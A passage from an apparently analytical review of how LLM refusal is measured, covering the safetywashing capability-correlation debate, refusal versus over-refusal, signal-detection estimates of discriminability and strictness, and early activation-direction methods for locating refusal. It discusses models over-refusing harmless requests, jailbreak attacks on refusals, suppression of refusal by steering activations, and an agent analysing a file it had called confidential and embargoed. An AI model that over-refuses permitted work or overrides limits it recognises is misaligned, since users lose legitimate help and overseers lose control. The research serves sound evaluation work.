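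Ren and colleagues also describe the correlations for the two tests of tendencies as low, which is misleading because the sycophancy correlation, −0.668, is strongly negative. More capable models tend to be more sycophantic, and ability predicts sycophancy about as well as it predicts a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers (a correlation of 0.621). This is possibly because a model has to work out what the user wants to hear before it can repeat it, and more capable models may be better at that. If so, sycophancy is a tendency that depends on a skill, and a strong correlation with capability doesn't show that a test measures only a capability.

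### How a weak correlation could hide two strong ones

Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which have been pretrained but not trained as chat assistants. For these models, the HarmBench correlations were strongly negative, at −0.655 for plain requests and between −0.615 and −0.792 under attack.

Base models have had little or no training in refusal, so refusals probably contribute little to these figures. HarmBench gives credit for failed attempts at harm, so a weak base model that rambles when asked for malware looks safer than a stronger one that writes working malware. The correlation therefore mostly reflects competence at the harmful task.

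Likewise, when more capable chat models comply, they should write better malware, which lowers their score. They may also be better at noticing that a request is harmful, which raises their score. The two effects could largely cancel out and leave a weak correlation like −0.182. If so, the correlation doesn't show that refusal is unrelated to ability. To find out, a tester would have to count refusals separately from failed attempts to help.

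Ren and colleagues describe the cyberattack requests in CyberSecEval 2 as a measure of refusal to assist. More capable chat models tended to refuse these requests more often, with a correlation between general capability and refusal of 0.404 in the preprint and 0.55 in the conference version. For base models, the correlation was −0.196 in the preprint and −0.25 in the conference version. Ren and colleagues take results like this to mean that chat training has improved models' ability to use their general capabilities to reduce the risk of misuse.

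The change of sign suggests that refusal is neither simply a capability nor simply independent of capability, because in either case its correlation with general ability should be fairly stable. The correlation depends on how developers trained the models being compared. It describes a population of models at a particular time, and a new training method could change it, so Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers reassess these correlations regularly as methods change.

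The correlation also varies with the topic of the request. In the conference version, the correlation for plain HarmBench requests was 0.24 for the category called "harmful", 0.09 for illegal activities and −0.37 for misinformation. These differences may be noise, or they may mean that developers trained models to refuse more strongly on some subjects than on others, which would fit a disposition better than a general skill.

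RuLES, a test of rule-following, avoids some of the trouble with harmful competence. It gives a model simple rules in 14 text scenarios and checks whether the model follows them. Breaking a simple rule presumably takes no special expertise, so weak models are unlikely to score well just because they lack skill. Among chat models, the correlation between rule-following and capability was 0.416 in straightforward cases, 0.235 when the user's messages had nothing to do with the rule, and 0.161 when the user tried to trick the model into breaking it. Capability seems to help a model follow a rule, but much less when the user is trying to get the model to break it. The weak results for attacks on refusals are therefore probably not just a side effect of HarmBench's scoring.

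### What 26 models can establish

With 26 independent models, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.39 in either direction to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. Of the three attack results, only −0.428 meets that threshold. The result for plain requests falls well short, and the preprint's figure for cyberattack requests barely passes. With 22 models, the threshold is about 0.42, which none of the six HarmBench topics reaches. Ren and colleagues also correlated results for each kind of attack separately with mathematics, knowledge and common sense. All nine correlations fall below the threshold, some only narrowly.

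The three negative results come from the same models and the same set of harmful requests, so they don't independently confirm one another. Anyone who computes dozens of correlations should also expect a few to pass a 5% threshold by chance.

The models aren't independent either. The 26 chat models come from eight developers, and eight of the models belong to a single family, Alibaba's Qwen-1.5. Models in the same family usually share much of their training data and their refusal policy. If the 26 models carried as much information as only 13 independent ones, the threshold would rise to about 0.55. The results for ETHICS, sycophancy and hazardous knowledge would still pass, but none of the preprint's refusal results would.

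Differences between developers can also create or hide a correlation. If one developer made weak but strict models and another made strong but permissive ones, refusal would fall as capability rose across all the models, even if each developer's larger models refused better than its smaller ones. Something like this is quite plausible here. On XSTest, Llama 2 was much stricter than a Mistral model. Yet in the preprint's ranking, the largest Llama 2 chat model has a capability score of 1.21 and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model has 0.72, a small gap on a scale that runs from below −7 to nearly 5.

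Newer models tend to be more capable, and their developers have usually had more practice at safety training, so the positive correlation for cyberattack requests could come from that practice rather than from ability. Strictness can also change from one release to the next, as it did with Claude Sonnet 5.

Ren and colleagues tested how much their capability scores depend on the choice of tests by leaving out one test at a time. Each omission had at most a small effect for base models, and the only medium effect for chat models came from leaving out a collection of hard reasoning problems. They don't report a similar check that leaves out one developer at a time, which would be more informative about refusal. Fitting separate trends within each developer's models would also help, although most developers in the sample contributed only two or three models.

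The refusal results are therefore compatible with a moderate negative relationship, no relationship or a weak positive one. But refusal under attack is unlikely to follow general ability as closely as moral knowledge does. A true correlation of 0.8 would be very unlikely to produce three negative results, even with fewer than 13 independent models.

### Is a correlated safety test a bad one?

A safety test can be useful even if it correlates with capability, though the safetywashing critique is sometimes taken to imply otherwise. Suppose more capable models are better at telling a worried parent from a poisoner. A good test of this skill would correlate with capability, and the more capable models would be safer in that respect.

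Ren and colleagues accept this in the conference version. They write that a strong correlation between a meaningful safety measure and capability is a good outcome, because larger models may largely solve the problem. They advise people who build tests to look for problems with a low correlation, since scaling won't fix those, and people who develop safety techniques to try to raise the correlation, so that safety improves automatically as models do. On this view, making refusal rise with ability would be an achievement for safety training, not a sign that the tests had failed.

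A low correlation doesn't show that a test is good, either. A test that assigned scores at random would have an expected correlation of zero with everything. Both versions of the paper acknowledge this, and the conference version mentions flawed datasets and too little data as possible causes of a low correlation. These problems could plausibly affect refusal tests.

Researchers can take one model, train it in two ways and compare the results, which holds most of the underlying capability fixed. The correlation across models is then arguably irrelevant, and this is a reasonable defence of many experiments on refusal. Ren and colleagues answer that the practice of controlling for capability tends not to last. In image recognition, for example, early work on corrupted images controlled for general accuracy, but later work drifted back to measures that didn't. If a score is popular and easy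 to raise by making models more capable, people will raise it that way.

They would prefer measures that remove capability by design, and their best example concerns calibration, which means how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers often use the Brier score, for which lower is better. If *c* is the model's confidence and *p*(*c*) is how often it is right at that confidence, the score splits into two averages:

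Brier score = average of (*p*(*c*) − *c*)² + average of *p*(*c*)(1 − *p*(*c*))

The left-hand term is the calibration error, and the right-hand term is small when the model is nearly always right. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, so the left-hand term is 0 for both. But the first has a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second has 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated when it isn't.

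Among the chat models in Ren and colleagues' study, Brier scores on a broad knowledge test had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while a measure based only on calibration error had a correlation of 0.201. Both measures were arranged so that higher was better. Both are meant to describe calibration, but the Brier score mostly tracks accuracy when used to compare models.

A refusal score has a similar defect if it combines how well a model recognises harm with how readily it declines, or with its inability to carry out the harmful task. The score's correlation with capability then depends on which of these components varies most among the models tested. It would be better to measure each component separately and report its capabilities correlation, which neither version of *Safetywashing* does for refusal.

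### Comparing refusal tests with one another

Desai and colleagues' comparison of 53 models on 56 tests partly addresses these problems. The models come from 31 families and include proprietary ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several from OpenAI, but none of the leading models of late 2026. The researchers labelled each test with the concept it is meant to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. They dropped four tests that no longer separated good models from average ones and four that mostly measured whether models used the right answer format, which left 48. To estimate uncertainty, they resampled whole families of models, a sensible way to allow for similarity within a family.

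Capability tests were largely interchangeable. Model rankings on reasoning tests agreed with rankings on knowledge tests about as well as with rankings on other reasoning tests. Safety tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour also correlated more strongly with capability tests than with tests of other safety concepts, but the difference in average absolute correlation was only 0.04.

Refusal and over-refusal were the exceptions. Refusal tests paired with over-refusal tests had an average correlation of −0.42. A high over-refusal score means the model answers harmless requests, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The average correlation was −0.51 for models released before October 2024 and −0.30 for later ones, so the conflict persists but may have eased somewhat.

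Desai and colleagues also checked whether the over-refusal part of OR-Bench actually measures capability. For each kind of capability test (reasoning, knowledge and comprehension), they took the average strength of its correlation with OR-Bench and subtracted the average strength of OR-Bench's correlation with other over-refusal tests. The differences ranged from −0.62 to −0.52. Because a correlation's strength can't exceed 1, OR-Bench's correlations with each kind of capability test averaged at most 0.48 in strength. In this larger and more recent sample, a model's general ability is a poor guide to how often it refuses harmless requests.

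However, refusal scores can correlate with reasoning scores when the refusal test uses multiple-choice questions. One part of SG-Bench, a safety benchmark, asks the model to pick one of two options. Desai and colleagues label it a refusal test, but its rankings had correlations of 0.51 and 0.50 with two reasoning tests, and it grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with tests in which models write a reply and another model judges it. The link with reasoning seemed weaker in an analysis of individual answers.

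Desai and colleagues used a regression to predict how well two tests agree from whether they share a concept and whether they share a scoring format. When they distinguished three formats, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between tests scored by an AI judge and all others, it was 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept. Knowing that an AI judge scores both tests therefore predicts their agreement better than knowing that both are meant to measure the same concept.

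For refusal, this has at least two possible explanations. Choosing the safe option from a list may test whether a model can recognize a safe response, which would depend on reasoning, while writing a reply shows whether it actually declines. That would support the view that refusal combines a capability and a disposition. Alternatively, the multiple-choice format may reward skills unrelated to safety, such as following instructions to answer with a single letter. The data can't separate these explanations because few refusal tests exist in both formats with the same content.

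The same doubt applies to the contrast between moral knowledge and refusal in *Safetywashing*. ETHICS, SafetyBench and the test of hazardous knowledge all have fixed answers, as do most of the 12 capability tests, whereas HarmBench uses a classifier to score free replies. Format may therefore explain some of the gap between the correlations of 0.822 and −0.182. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in which an AI judge scores free replies, had a correlation of 0.787 with capability in Ren and colleagues' data.

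Refusal can also interfere with tests of knowledge. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions, and Desai and colleagues scored the refusals as wrong. If more capable models increasingly refuse such questions, the strong link between general ability and measured hazardous knowledge will weaken, even though the models still have the knowledge.

### One trait or two?

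The negative correlation between refusal and over-refusal scores doesn't show whether they reflect one trait or two. Desai and colleagues investigated this with individual answers, using the logistic model for capabilities with the slope *a* fixed at 1, which gives σ(θ − *b*). They let θ stand for whatever trait a test measures. For each pair of tests, they fitted one version with one θ per model for both tests and another with a separate θ per model for each test. They fitted both to 80% of the answers and used them to predict the rest.

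Allowing separate traits improved the predictions' AUROC by 0.021 on average for two refusal tests and by 0.010 for two over-refusal tests. For a refusal test paired with an over-refusal test, the improvement was 0.062, the largest for any combination of concepts. Desai and colleagues conclude that refusal and over-refusal need separate traits.

A single trait could produce the same result, however. Suppose that models differ only in strictness. A correct answer is a refusal on the refusal test and a helpful reply on the over-refusal test, so strictness raises one score and lowers the other. Take three models with strictness 2, 0 and −2, and set the difficulty of every question to 0:

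| Strictness | Correct on harmful requests | Correct on harmless requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

In this kind of statistical model, the estimate of θ depends only on the total number of questions a test taker gets right. If the two tests are equally long, all three language models get the same θ, and the shared-trait version can't distinguish them. The separate-trait version gives them 2, 0 and −2 on the refusal test and −2, 0 and 2 on the over-refusal test. These values fit perfectly, so the separate-trait version would fit much better than the shared-trait version even though only one trait exists.

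The usual remedy is to reverse-code one of the tests, which here would mean scoring every refusal as 1 on both. Desai and colleagues explain that their shared-trait version can't represent an inverse relationship, so they reverse-coded the privacy and unsafe-behaviour tests, which have strong negative correlations with capability. Separate traits then improved the predictions for pairs of unsafe-behaviour and capability tests by only 0.016. They don't mention reverse-coding for refusal or over-refusal in that explanation or in the appendix with the equations. If they left those tests as they were, the figure of 0.062 is not good evidence for two traits.

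The correlation of −0.42 might seem to settle the matter, since a single trait with opposite effects should give something close to −1. But noisy or mismatched tests pull correlations towards zero. If *r*ₐ is how well refusal tests agree with one another and *r*ᵦ is how well over-refusal tests do, the standard correction for this gives

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*r*ₐ × *r*ᵦ).

With illustrative values of 0.3 and 0.6, a true correlation of −1 would appear as −0.42. Such values are plausible because refusal tests often agree only weakly with each other. It is equally possible that a second trait, such as skill at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, raises both scores and so weakens the negative correlation.

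Refitting the two versions with the over-refusal tests reverse-coded would help show whether models differ in skill as well as strictness. If strictness explains nearly everything, the advantage of separate traits should shrink to about what it is for two tests of the same kind. If models also differ in skill, some of the extra advantage should remain. Desai and colleagues have published their models' answers and scores for individual questions, so other researchers could run this check without retesting the models.

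## Telling harmful requests apart and being willing to refuse them

Given some assumptions, researchers can separate a model's skill at spotting harm from its strictness using only its refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests. The method comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people decide whether a faint signal is present, such as an aircraft on a noisy radar screen.

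Researchers find that language models differ both in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones and in how strict they are about refusing. They also find that new instructions usually change a model's strictness more than its ability to tell requests apart.

### Apparent harm and a threshold

Suppose a model gives every request a score for how harmful it seems. The theory assumes only that the model behaves as if it had such a score, not that the number exists inside it. Harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, but scores vary within each group. A question about killing weeds may look slightly alarming, and a carefully worded request for malware may look innocent. The two groups' scores form overlapping bell curves, and the model refuses any request that scores above some threshold.

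Refusing a harmful request is a hit, and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. Lowering the threshold for refusal produces more hits but also more false alarms. The model can get more hits without more false alarms only if its curves for harmful and harmless requests overlap less.

Discriminability (d') is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their spread. The criterion (c) is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the centres. A model with a negative c refuses readily, and one with a positive c refuses only when a request seems quite harmful.

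A tester can't observe either quantity but can work out both from the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *FA*. Put the midpoint at 0 and let both curves be normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The harmful curve then has its centre at d'/2 and the harmless curve at −d'/2. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*, the shares of the two curves above the threshold are:

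*H* = Φ(d'/2 − c)

*FA* = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Let z be the inverse of Φ, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.95) = 1.645. Applying z to both equations gives z(*H*) = d'/2 − c and z(*FA*) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting one from the other leaves d', and adding them leaves −2c, so:

d' = z(*H*) − z(*FA*)

c = −(z(*H*) + z(*FA*)) / 2

Here are three invented models:

| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | d' | c |
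|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| B | 70% | 8% | 1.93 | 0.44 |
| C | 95% | 8% | 3.05 | −0.12 |

For model A, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so d' is 1.645 + 0.253 = 1.90 and c is −(1.645 − 0.253)/2 = −0.70.

A and B are about equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, even though B scores much worse on a test with only harmful requests, where A and C tie at 95%. If A's developer raised its threshold to match B's, A would refuse about 69% of harmful requests and 8% of harmless ones, close to B's rates. No change of threshold could make A match C's rates on both kinds of request. The two-sided response model already separated strictness from skill, but here each has its own number, and a tester can estimate both from just two refusal rates.

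### What the formulas assume

The formulas assume that both curves have the same spread. That may be wrong for refusal, because harmful requests range from blatant to very subtle. Suppose the harmful curve is 1.5 times as wide as the harmless one, and its centre is 2 harmless-curve standard deviations higher. With the threshold at the centre of the harmful curve, the formula gives a d' of 2.0. If the model becomes stricter and the threshold drops to the centre of the harmless curve, the formula gives 1.33, although neither curve has moved. A small change in d' that comes with a large change in c may therefore be an artefact of the equal-spread assumption.

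The formulas also don't give a finite value when a model refuses all or none of a set of requests, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests, so a model that refuses *h* of *n* harmful requests has a corrected hit rate of (*h* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1). This makes a perfect score depend on the number of requests in the test. A model that makes no mistakes on 8 harmful and 20 harmless requests gets a d' of 3.57, while one that makes none on 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests gets 6.02.

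Both d' and c depend on the test as well as the model. Suppose model C is given subtler harmful requests, whose centre is only 2 units above that of the harmless ones. It still refuses 8% of harmless requests but now refuses only 72% of harmful ones, which gives a d' of 2.0 and a c of about 0.4. These values are almost the same as B's, even though C itself hasn't changed. Models can be safely compared only if they all get the same requests.

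### What a system prompt changes

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. Their prompts had eight different priorities:

- answering directly
- refusing unsafe requests
- asking for clarification
- relying on sufficient evidence
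- following higher-ranking instructions
- distrusting instructions inside quoted text
- giving safe partial help
- treating harmful text as material to analyse

They wrote each kind at three levels of clarity, from a vague "Be safety-first when responding" to explicit rules with a fallback for uncertain cases. Three wordings at each level brought the total to 72 prompts. They tested 13 models. They gave the ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests from HarmBench and XSTest.

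Gupta and Tanwisuth report each effect size as a partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains after excluding the variation that other factors explain.

| Factor | Effect on d' | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|
| Which model it was | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Kind of system prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of the prompt | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

The average criterion fell from 0.553 under prompts that prioritised answering to 0.302 under prompts that prioritised refusing, and it fell for all 13 models. For a model with the average d' of about 2.37, this shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 81% and of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. Clearer prompts also lowered the criterion, from 0.506 to 0.363, while the average d' stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

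The kind of prompt had a small effect on d', which averaged 2.46 under the answering prompts and 2.25 under the prompts about evidence. It isn't obvious why asking for direct answers would help a model recognise harm. At least part of the difference could come from the criterion, which was also highest under the answering prompts. If harmful requests vary more than harmless ones, a higher criterion raises the calculated d' even when the model is no better at telling them apart.

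The differences between models are much larger, with d' ranging from 0.98 to 4.08. To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three proprietary models on only 28 to 30 requests each. The set that all 13 models answered had 20 harmless requests and only 8 harmful ones. The d' values for Gemini 3.1 Pro (4.08), GPT-6 Astra (3.14) and Claude Opus 5.5 (2.88) are therefore too unreliable to rank these models. The main finding still holds among the ten open-weight models alone, where the kind of prompt had an effect of 0.063 on d' and 0.360 on c.

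The scoring is a bigger concern. The judge, a small model called Llama-3.1-8B, sorted each response into one of six categories without seeing the request. One person labelled 105 responses from the proprietary models and agreed with the final automated label on 68.6% of them. The labels matched for 18 of 21 refusals but only 5 of 27 cases of "safe help", such as declining to write malware and offering security advice instead.

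The calculation of d' counts only outright refusals, so safe help or a clarifying question in response to a harmful request counts as a miss. About a third of all responses were clarifying questions. Some models may therefore have a low d' or a high c because of how they decline, even if they rarely give harmful help. All 250 harmless requests came from XSTest and 400 of the 600 harmful ones came from HarmBench, so differences in style between the two tests may have made harmful and harmless requests easier to tell apart.

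### Deciding whether to act

Research on whether a model should act at all offers cleaner evidence that the criterion can move by itself, though it doesn't concern harmful requests. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, built a test called FlipAct. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool would be wise. A simple rule gives the strength of the evidence for acting:

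Δ*U* = |*v*| − |*v* + δμ|

Here *v* is how far the situation is from normal, δ is the direction of the tool's effect (+1 or −1) and μ is its strength, from 1 to 3. A very dry room has *v* = −2. A humidifier that adds 2 brings it to 0, so Δ*U* = 2 − 0 = 2 and the right answer is yes. A dangerously wet room has *v* = 3, so the same humidifier gives Δ*U* = 3 − 5 = −2 and the right answer is no. To answer both questions correctly, the model has to know what a humidifier does and take the state of the room into account.

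The rule puts every question on one scale with a fixed zero, which ordinary refusal tests lack. Dong and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's answers:

P(yes) = σ(*a*(Δ*U* − τ))

The slope *a* is the model's sensitivity and corresponds to d'. The criterion τ is the amount of evidence at which the model answers yes half the time, so a high τ means the model is reluctant to act.

Across 44 open models, sensitivity generally rose with size within a family. In the Qwen3 family, it rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. Qwen3.5 was an exception, peaking at 9 billion. The criterion seemed to depend more on the individual model than on its size. Two releases of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model had criteria of 2.18 and −1.10, so the first was biased against acting and the second was biased toward it.

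Dong and colleagues also changed the criterion deliberately. They found a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponded to answering yes, and added it while the model was running. They then trained four models to imitate copies of themselves altered this way. The criterion fell from 2.33 to −2.11 in Qwen3-8B and from 3.47 to 0.19 in a Mistral model. Sensitivity did not change significantly in any of the four, but this doesn't show that it stayed the same. A further statistical test ruled out changes larger than 0.12 for two of the models and was inconclusive for Qwen3-8B and the Mistral model.

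Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity by about 0.5 to 1.2, but it also moved the criterion close to zero. Dong and colleagues could shift the criterion without much effect on sensitivity, but they didn't find a way to raise sensitivity without also shifting the criterion.

It's less clear how general the criterion is. A model's criterion on FlipAct had almost no correlation (−0.01) with its readiness to use tools on another benchmark, When2Call. In a few models, most of the apparent reluctance was a preference for the word "no". Yet when the researchers shifted a model's criterion on FlipAct, its readiness to act also rose on every other benchmark they scored. A model's initial criterion may depend on the type of question, even if the same intervention shifts it for every type.

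*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used d' and c to study 17 models working as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Each of its 263 pairs contains a sound task and a near-identical one with a flaw, such as contradictory instructions, that should make the agent decline or ask a question. Stopping at a flawed task is again different from refusing a harmful request. The models' d' ranged from 0.99 to 2.06 and their c from 0.01 to 0.85. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly the same d' (1.78 and 1.73) but very different values of c (0.47 and 0.01). Across all 17 models, the published values of d' and c have a correlation of −0.01, so how well a model picked out flawed tasks did not predict how readily it stopped.

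Liu and colleagues also added a strongly worded instruction to be careful. Claude Opus 4.7 became far more cautious, with c falling from 0.01 to −0.65, but its d' barely changed, and it did worse overall because it declined so many sound tasks. The same instruction also raised d' in Gemini 3 Flash, from 1.49 to 1.90, and in DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 1.32 to 1.80. The researchers had written the instruction with the benchmark's types of flaw in mind, so they were also telling the models what to look for.

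Some controls that seem likely to move only the threshold also change sensitivity. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, using factual questions. Temperature changed both, although the prediction was that it would move only the threshold.

### Why studies disagree about the trade-off

Studies of many models conflict on whether over-refusal and harmful compliance trade off. Three suggest a strong trade-off. Cui and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between how often models refused toxic prompts and how often they refused safe ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.836 between safety scores and over-refusal rates, and Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones. But Al Hasan and Biswas found essentially no correlation between over-refusal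 and harmful compliance in 21 models (−0.032), and a study of 72 models found almost none (−0.099).

Signal detection theory offers an explanation for how over-refusal and harmful compliance correlate across models. If models differ only in their refusal thresholds, the stricter ones refuse more harmless requests and comply with fewer harmful ones, so the two error rates are negatively correlated. The correlation is positive if models differ only in discriminability, because those that are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones make fewer errors of both kinds. When models differ in both ways, the effects can cancel out, leaving little or no correlation.

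The formulas for d' and c make this precise. Let *M* = 1 − *H* be the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse. Then z(*M*) = c − d'/2 and z(*FA*) = −c − d'/2. When these are multiplied out to get their covariance across models, the terms that involve both d' and c cancel, leaving:

covariance = Var(d')/4 − Var(c)

The sign depends only on which quantity varies more. If d' and c are uncorrelated across models, as they nearly are in Liu and colleagues' data, the correlation between the two transformed error rates is:

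(Var(d')/4 − Var(c)) / (Var(d')/4 + Var(c))

The correlation is zero when the standard deviation of d' is twice that of c. In Liu and colleagues' data, the standard deviations are about 0.26 for d' and 0.24 for c, which gives a correlation of −0.57, so differences in threshold affect the correlation more than differences in d' do.

An individual model can still face a trade-off even if the correlation across models is zero. If its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones stays the same, it can only refuse fewer harmless requests by letting more harmful ones through. *RISA* (2026) varied the refusal threshold in a system that inspects a model's initial response, and found that raising it slightly reduced over-refusal but could also weaken protection against harmful prompts.

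Al Hasan and Biswas did not calculate d' or c, but they published OR-Bench error rates for five of their models, which we can use to estimate both roughly. The estimates are rough because the study counts an answer as harmful compliance only if its content is unsafe, so a harmless answer to a toxic prompt counts as a success, just as a refusal does.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | d' | c |
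|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.0 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | 4.5 | −0.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 5.4 | −0.3 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.4 | −0.5 |

(Falcon's values use the correction for a rate of zero and assume 600 toxic prompts.)

Llama and DeepSeek-R1 differ mainly in their thresholds, while Qwen and Airavata differ mainly in discriminability. The correlation between the two error rates across these five models is −0.04, close to the figure for all 21. Removing only Airavata changes it to −0.60, and removing only DeepSeek-R1 changes it to 0.97. These results don't establish what happened in the other 16 models, but they show that a correlation near zero can mask two strong patterns and depend heavily on which models a study includes.

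*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models, each controlling a simulated robot in a hospital room. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as giving one patient medicine labelled for another, and 270 harmless rewrites that matched them as closely as possible in length and sentence structure. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response to a harmful instruction violated principles of medical ethics. The violation rate averaged 54.4% and the over-refusal rate 11.9%.

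The correlation between these rates was only −0.099 across all 72 models, but it was −0.893 among the seven Claude models and −0.821 among the seven Gemini models. Nakao and Takemoto describe this as a trade-off within model families that doesn't appear across all models.

A likely reason, which neither study tested, is that models from one company have fairly similar discriminability (d') and differ mostly in threshold (c). Discriminability probably varies much more in the full set, which ranges from 0.6 billion to 685 billion parameters and covers more than two years of releases. Larger open-weight models and newer models did have lower violation rates. If the formula for the correlation applies roughly here, the spread of d' would be about half that of c among the Claude models and about 1.8 times that of c in the full set.

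The evidence for this explanation is thin. It covers only seven models, and Nakao and Takemoto decided to look within the two families after noticing that some models in those families had unusually high over-refusal. They don't report the same correlation for the Llama or Qwen families, which would be a useful check.

The violation rate may also not simply measure failure to refuse. When Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder to behave responsibly, a small medical model called MedGemma refused 96.3% of the harmless instructions, yet its violation rate on the harmful ones was still at least 71.9%. A model that refuses every instruction it rates as harmful enough should not behave like that, unless it rates harmless instructions as more harmful than harmful ones. Perhaps the judge sometimes found an ethical violation even when the robot declined to act. For example, some instructions tell the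 robot to ignore an emergency alarm, and a robot that does nothing has in effect obeyed.

### Is discriminability a pure capability?

A model's d' is calculated from what it refuses, so it can depend on how reliably the model acts on what it recognises as well as on how well it recognises harmful requests. There is still a good case for treating d' as the capability in refusal and c as the disposition, because making a model stricter doesn't improve its d', system prompts usually have little effect on d', and the similar quantity in FlipAct tends to grow with model size.

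A model that recognises harm perfectly and refuses 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones would have a d' of 4.65. If further training made it more compliant, it might still recognise every harmful request but refuse only 70% of them, more or less at random. With its refusal rate for harmless requests unchanged, its d' would fall to 2.85. The formula therefore treats an unreliable inclination to refuse partly as poor discrimination.

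Liu and colleagues saw something similar in their agents. Some tasks had flaws that became visible only during the work, and in 74% of failures on these tasks, the agent carried on after the flaw had appeared in a tool's output. That alone doesn't prove the agent recognised the flaw, but in one case GPT-5.4 stated that a file was confidential and under embargo, and then analysed it anyway.

Training may have had this kind of effect on a model in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study. Llama-3.3-70B had a d' of 2.29. DeepSeek trained a Llama model of the same size on examples of reasoning, and the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, had a d' of 0.98. The extra training seems unlikely to have removed the knowledge needed to recognise a dangerous request. It more plausibly weakened the connection between recognising harm and refusing. The lower d' could also be a result of the study's limit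 of 512 tokens (short pieces of text) per response. Models like DeepSeek's often reason at length before they answer, so the limit may have cut some responses off before any refusal.

Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model can have a capability without showing it under default conditions. If an instruction raises a model's d', as it did for Gemini 3 Flash on flawed tasks, the model presumably already had the greater skill. A d' measured under one prompt is therefore better treated as a lower bound on the capability.

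People also disagree about which requests are harmful. For *PowerBench* (2026), a test of requests that would shift power, people labeled 60 responses as harmful or not, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.42. Labeling requests raises similar problems. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), two annotators couldn't judge some cases without context and chose to label the ambiguous ones non-harmful. That's a reasonable convention, but a model whose developer made the opposite choice would lose points for following its developer's policy.

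Even modest disagreement between the tester and the developer's policy can lower d' considerably. Suppose model C follows the policy as well as before, refusing 95% of what it calls harmful and 8% of what it calls harmless. If the tester disagrees with the policy about one request in ten in each group, C's measured rates become 86.3% and 16.7%. Its d' falls from 3.05 to 2.06, so it looks hardly better than A or B. A low d' can therefore mean that the model and the tester differ on which requests are harmful.

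One way to avoid this problem is to score the model against its own behaviour. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then sent the same requests in a fresh conversation. A hit is a predicted refusal that happens, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about harm. The models predicted their own refusals well, with d' between 2.40 and 3.51, but d' fell to between 0.5 and 2.1 for requests that a model refused only some of the time.

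Good discrimination didn't guarantee accurate predictions, though. Llama 3.1 405B had a d' of 3.29 but predicted refusal far too readily, with a criterion (c) of −0.86, so only 80.0% of its predictions were right. GPT-5.2 had the lowest d' but was right 88.9% of the time because its criterion was closer to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted refusal 60 times and compliance only 3 times, so it refused less often than it predicted. A model's threshold for predicting refusal can therefore differ from its threshold for refusing, which is a reason not to rely on models' own descriptions of their policies.

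## Where a model recognises harm and where it produces refusal

Refusal rates can't show whether a model that answers a harmful request failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and answered anyway. Researchers can investigate this in open-weight models by reading and changing the numbers a model computes while it processes a request. In most of the models they have examined, information about harm and the signal that leads to refusal are at least partly separate. Researchers can often suppress refusal while leaving most of the model's knowledge in place, but the separation is much cleaner in some models than in others.

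### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which later layers use to compute the next token. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The points for requests that share a property, such as being harmful, often lie on the same side of that space, so a single direction can represent that property.

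A simple way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another:

*r* = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

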